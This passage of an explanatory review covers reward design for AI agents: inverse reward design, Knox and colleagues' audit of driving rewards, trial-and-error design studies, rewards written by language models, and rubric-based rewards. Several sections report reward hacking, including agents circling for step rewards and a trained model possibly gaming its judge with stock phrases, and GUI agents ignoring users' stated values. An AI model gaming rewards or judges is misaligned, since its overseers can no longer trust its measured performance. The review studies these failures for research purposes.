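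*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes a prior over possible true rewards that the agent can update. If every reward in the prior treats lava as harmless, the robot will cross it confidently. The agent must know what the designer had in mind during training. If the designer had considered lava and decided it was harmless, but the robot doesn't know this, it will take a needless detour.

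It can be hard to write a single reward that works in many environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes having the designer write a separate reward for each environment. A carmaker could write one reward for motorways that covers gaps and speed, and another for car parks that covers pedestrians and scratches. The agent then looks for true rewards that would explain all the written ones. For each candidate true reward, it multiplies together the probabilities that the designer would have written each of these rewards.

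This multiplication assumes that, given the true reward, the designer writes each reward independently of the others. In practice, a designer may copy the first reward and make small changes. Suppose our robot's designer writes a grass-avoiding reward for a second environment with the same two paths. The robot should now be 98.5% sure that the designer dislikes grass if the second reward is independent evidence, but should remain 89% sure if the designer copied the first. If the robot treats a copied mistake as independent evidence, it will become more confident in the mistake.

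### When the user misunderstands the agent

Inverse reward design allows for a designer who forgot about lava. But a user may also be wrong about what the agent can do or what its actions lead to. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, describe someone who asks a robot for tea and tells it to climb a ladder to fetch the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders. If it knows what the user believes about it, it can work out that they expected to end up with good tea in the cup and the ladder by the cupboard. It can then ask which of these the user cares about and look for another way to achieve it.

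*Expectation Alignment* extends this approach to rewards. In its main example, a robot can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user mixes them up, so the reward they write to reach the safe state leads the robot to the unsafe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that no reward could both look right to this user and work correctly, so looking for a single true reward is a mistake.

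Their example depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a button. A reward for reaching the safe state would look right to the user and also work, because the robot knows which button leads there. The example is therefore a better argument against rewarding actions the user misunderstands than against the idea of a true reward.

One algorithm first works out what the robot would do if the user's beliefs were correct. A state that no optimal policy would visit might be one the user wants to avoid, and a state that every optimal policy would visit might be a goal. The robot then uses its own, correct model to look for a policy that avoids every state of the first kind and visits every state of the second. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, it asks about the states that cause a conflict, with questions such as "Do I need to avoid this?"

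Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five types of grid world. It asked 1.4 to 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid's type and size, and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. By design, the resulting policies met all of the simulated users' expectations. A version of inverse reward design violated about one to six expectations on average. This is only weak evidence of how the original method would perform, because the researchers replaced its probability calculation with fixed rewards and penalties.

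The algorithm also relies on an accurate account of the user's beliefs. Suppose the user thinks a corridor is closed, but the robot thinks the user knows it is open. The robot may read the written reward as permission to use the corridor, although the user never considered that route. It could then go, without asking, somewhere the user wanted it to avoid.

### Learning from choices the user makes anyway

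Some systems learn what a user wants from choices the user already has to make while working. Shapiro and Gervasio describe INCA, an assistant that helps people schedule the response to a hazardous material spill. INCA shows the user several possible schedules, the user picks one to develop further, and this repeats until a schedule is acceptable. INCA also learns from each choice that the user prefers that schedule to the others on the screen.

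INCA scores schedules with a weighted sum of their features and adjusts the weights using a modified perceptron algorithm. The basic algorithm changes the weights only when the user rejects the highest-scoring schedule. It increases the weights of features that the chosen schedule has more of than the rejected one, and reduces the weights of features it has less of.

Suppose speed and safety each have a weight of 1. One schedule has 6 units of speed and 2 of safety, for a score of 8, and another has 2 of speed and 5 of safety, for a score of 7. The user picks the second. It has 4 fewer units of speed and 3 more of safety than the first, so with a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.6 for speed and 1.3 for safety. The first schedule now scores 6.2 and the second 7.7.

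In experiments, INCA learned different users' preferences in this way, and it learned faster when users gave more detailed guidance. A user can ask only for a better schedule, or give more detail by specifying the action, start time and resources for a particular hazard.

Shapiro and Gervasio planned to use the same method for the cars in the freeway experiment. A passenger who disagreed with the car would say "Slow down!", and the car would raise its estimate for slowing down in that situation relative to what it had been doing. They predicted that passengers would correct the car less often as it learned, until it was driving as well as its skill allowed. They proposed measuring both how often passengers corrected the car and how satisfied they were, which is sensible because corrections can also stop when a passenger falls asleep, gives up, or fails to notice a danger.

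Choices also only give information about the options the user sees. If every schedule INCA offers is slow, the user can't show how much they value speed. A designer could fix this by occasionally including an option that reveals more about the user's preferences, though this would sometimes mean showing a worse schedule.

If no weighted sum of the features fits the user's choices, a basic perceptron never settles on fixed weights. In the pickle example, the person would choose ice cream over nothing, a pickle over nothing, and ice cream alone over both together. The first two choices require positive weights for ice cream and pickles, but the third requires a negative weight for pickles. As long as the person keeps making all three choices, the algorithm keeps changing the weights, which at least gives the designer a sign that the model is wrong.

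## How well do written rewards match what users want?

Most designers don't assess the user's utility. They write a reward, watch what the agent does, and edit the reward until the behaviour looks right. Researchers can judge the result by the designer's stated objective, by whether the agent completes its task, or by users' opinions, though few of the studies below asked users.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

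In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. They examined ten closely and had to ask the papers' authors for details on nine, because only one paper fully described its reward and training set-up. They propose eight checks for finding flaws in a reward, most of which don't require training an agent.

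One check is whether a reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring its results. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly had such rewards, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes, like the goldfish driver's reward, discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten closely studied papers included hints like these about how to drive, and none of them separated the hints from the real objective or discussed a guarantee like the one potentials provide.

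Another check is whether a reward function gives a higher total to a car that stays parked or to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine papers, and the crash scored higher in seven. This can easily happen when a reward function gives points for progress. If a car gets 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip scores 4,900 points, while staying parked scores zero.

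We can also calculate how much collision risk a reward accepts. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and let p be the chance of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(safe trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Let p be the probability of a safe trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. At that probability, the car makes an average of p/(1 − p) safe trips per crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip, the average distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip. Suppose a safe 10-kilometre trip is worth 100, a crash −200 and staying parked 0. Then p is two thirds, and driving has the higher expected reward whenever the car averages more than 25 kilometres per collision. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million.

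Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows the car about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so it shouldn't have to meet real safety standards, but the other eight should.

These calculations compare each reward with what Knox and colleagues assume people want. They didn't survey passengers, though few would probably prefer a certain crash to staying at home. The calculations also count later rewards in full, whereas nearly all the papers discounted them in training, so the trained cars may have behaved differently than the totals suggest.

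A huge collision penalty could teach an inexperienced car never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value during training. Either way, the final reward still reflects the risk people would accept.

Other checks only warn of possible flaws. A reward may leave out something that matters, such as passenger comfort, or count the same thing twice by penalising both collisions and repair costs. Tuning a reward by trial and error is another warning sign, and all eight research teams that described their design process had done this. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and called it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in such a complex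 domain. That seems right for subtle loopholes, but the comparison with a parked car takes only a few minutes.

### Experts working by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design rewards for a task with a known objective. All had some training or research experience in reinforcement learning; most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for an agent in a version of the hungry-thirsty world, where the aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

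To test a submitted reward, the researchers calculated the best policy under it and compared that policy's score on the true objective with the best achievable score. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. Only 14 passed when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed in at least one layout.

The main cause was that participants rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at every step and avoids the penalties the agent would risk by going to find food.

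Another participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. This worked when the food was near the water, but when they were far apart, the agent earned more reward by staying hungry. Booth and colleagues take such cases as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

They also report that 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts "overfit" their rewards to a particular algorithm or its settings. Each of the 15 had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The 68% seems less worrying than the 53%, because a discarded reward had to add only about 4 steps without hunger per 200-step episode to count as better, and participants were free to choose a reward that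 suited their own algorithm. Some participants still lost a lot. With one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 over all of training, while their final reward scored about 1,000.

A separate experiment provides better evidence that a reward's usefulness depends on the learner. The researchers trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents met the true objective. When they changed the discount factor for later rewards from 0.99 to 0.8 per step, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

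This supports searching for a new tuned reward whenever the agent changes, and suggests trying the plain objective first. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger did very badly in the original hungry-thirsty experiment, but here it was the best of 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms. Nearly all the participants added hints, although every algorithm they could choose could learn without them.

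Booth and colleagues studied only one small grid. However, they made writing a reward easier than usual by telling participants exactly what the agent should achieve. A carmaker would also have to work out what the car should achieve.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write and revise rewards much faster than a person. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the code for its simulator, and asked it to write 16 reward programs. They trained a robot with each reward and scored the robot on the task. They then gave GPT-4 the best reward and a record of how the value of each of its components had changed during training, and asked for 16 more. Each search lasted five rounds, and they ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidate rewards.

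Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Ma and colleagues measured this with the same task scores that had guided the search, so they were comparing the best of 400 candidates with a single human reward. The result therefore reflects the value of searching as much as GPT-4's skill at writing rewards. However, the training settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

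The reward with the best task score may not produce the behaviour people prefer. In a further experiment by Ma and colleagues, a person described in words how a simulated humanoid should change the way it ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty other people then watched videos of this runner and of the one trained with Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human feedback, even though it was slower. This evidence is direct, but it comes from only one task and a small group.

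In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such rewards are without a large search. In most of their experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for small grid puzzles, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table shows the average success rate near the end of training for four of the nine puzzles.

| Puzzle | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
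|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava field | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two puzzles, agents did best with no added reward. One failed reward for the key-and-door puzzle gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles, much like the bicycle agent described earlier. The key-and-door agent solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

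Revision was automatic. A program trained the agent briefly, looked for warning signs such as a high reward with a low success rate, and then sent the model a diagnosis and a list of common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues sent only the scores and asked for a better reward, success fell to 68.6% in the key-and-door puzzle and 11.5% in the corridor. When they included the list of mistakes but no diagnosis, success was 87.6% in the puzzle and 70.7% in the corridor.

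Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model what to avoid, which a designer can do at the start. Wang and colleagues tried this with three models on the same two puzzles. Revision did not give a statistically reliable improvement over the first attempt in any of the six comparisons. However, each comparison had only ten runs, so they could have missed a real benefit. Claude Opus 5, for example, went from 84.2% to 99.9% in the corridor after revision.

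Automatic revision can also make a good reward worse. The program treated a low success rate as one sign that a robot was exploiting the reward, but two of the simulated robots had tasks with no definition of success. The program recorded their success rate as zero and warned the model of exploitation in every round. In response, the model removed useful parts of the reward. A person watching the robot run would probably have noticed the mistake.

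Wang and colleagues measured task performance and didn't study human correction, so their results don't show whether users would be happy with what the agents did during the task.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends limiting the damage from a badly written reward by having the language model supply only a potential, which is a score from 0 to 1 for each state. Unlike a bad Eureka reward, a bad score then can't change which policy is best. But a potential can't fix an objective that leaves out something the user cares about.

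### A checklist as a reward

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no simple test of success. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, train a language model to do such tasks by scoring its answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The question is the model's observation and the answer is its action, so this is a reward on observation and action. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

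r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Training works as follows:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets, and the weighted sum gives the reward.
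4. The learning algorithm makes the answers that scored better than the others more likely in future.

This approach needs many assessments. Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 questions in each of two subjects, medicine and science, and had language models make the assessments in place of users. Using the same short list of general criteria for every question would have taken less work, but it gave worse results because the list left out what mattered for each question.

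The weighted sum assumes that the criteria are additively independent, meaning that meeting one adds the same value regardless of which others the answer meets. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the likely cause | 0.7 | Yes | No |
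| Has a reassuring tone | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending a dangerous dose | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Training would favour answer A, although it could poison the child. Because the scores are added, a good explanation and a kind tone can outweigh a dangerous dose, though they don't make it acceptable. The designer could fix this by changing the second criterion to "explains the likely cause and avoids recommending a dangerous dose". Answer A would then score 0.45, and B would still score 0.66. The new criterion acts as a joint term, as in generalized additive independence.

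Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, instead of summing scores for each criterion. The judge can take interactions between criteria into account, but the designer can't see how it weighs them. This version did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's overall score without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. We would expect such brittleness if the criteria interact, but badly chosen weights could also explain it.

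Some of the improvement came from the reference answers. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the judge always gave a single score, but the information it received differed between versions.

| What the judge had during training | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
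| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped more than either.

HealthBench measures agreement with criteria written by physicians, which is closer to users' interests than a robot's task score, but it doesn't measure what patients think. It is also unclear how much of the gains Gunjal and colleagues measured came from exploiting the judge, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. If it accepted "side effects may occur" as an adequate warning about a medicine, the model in training could learn to add that phrase to every answer, which would raise its score in both places without helping any patient. Having physicians grade a sample of answers would be a better test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is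 harder to attribute to exploiting the judge because its questions have known answers, but it was also much smaller.

Rubrics can also help when the correct answer is known, because a model may reach it by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics. It also reports a study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with definite answers worked better than using either alone.

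### Preferences the user never stated

A rubric can include only the preferences that somebody thought to write down. Agents that shop or book travel online often receive much less guidance than a rubric provides. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents on copies of real websites, with 14 tasks such as buying shoes or renting a car. Some instructions described a user with a particular value, such as tradition, or a specific preference, such as vegan food, while others gave only the task.

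When the instructions gave only the task, the agents tended to choose cheap or popular options and to finish in as few steps as possible. Any pair of shoes completes the task "buy a pair of shoes", so the success rate doesn't measure whether the user would have wanted the pair the agent chose.

Telling agents what the user valued or preferred usually helped. Agents told that the user valued tradition, for instance, looked for family-owned cafés. But "discount" and "best seller" badges often overrode these instructions. When the user had a stated value, the agent based on GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. Badges still reduced the number of steps after the researchers controlled for the type of task, which they did because some tasks were shorter to begin with. Agents sometimes gave poor reasons for their choices, such as that organic milk was innovative.

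The researchers judged whether each final choice matched the value or preference in the instructions. The users were fictional, so the study shows what agents do by default but not how often real people would be satisfied with the results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may have different defaults.

A default that suits most users may still be a bad choice. Suppose 60% of shoppers value a cheap pair of shoes at 10 and a sturdy pair at 6, while 40% value the cheap pair at 2 and the sturdy pair at 12. Most prefer the cheap pair, but its average value is 6.8, compared with 8.4 for the sturdy pair. An agent that asks each user which pair they want achieves an average of 10.8. It should therefore ask before buying, unless the time and annoyance of answering outweigh the 2.4 gained over always buying the sturdy pair.
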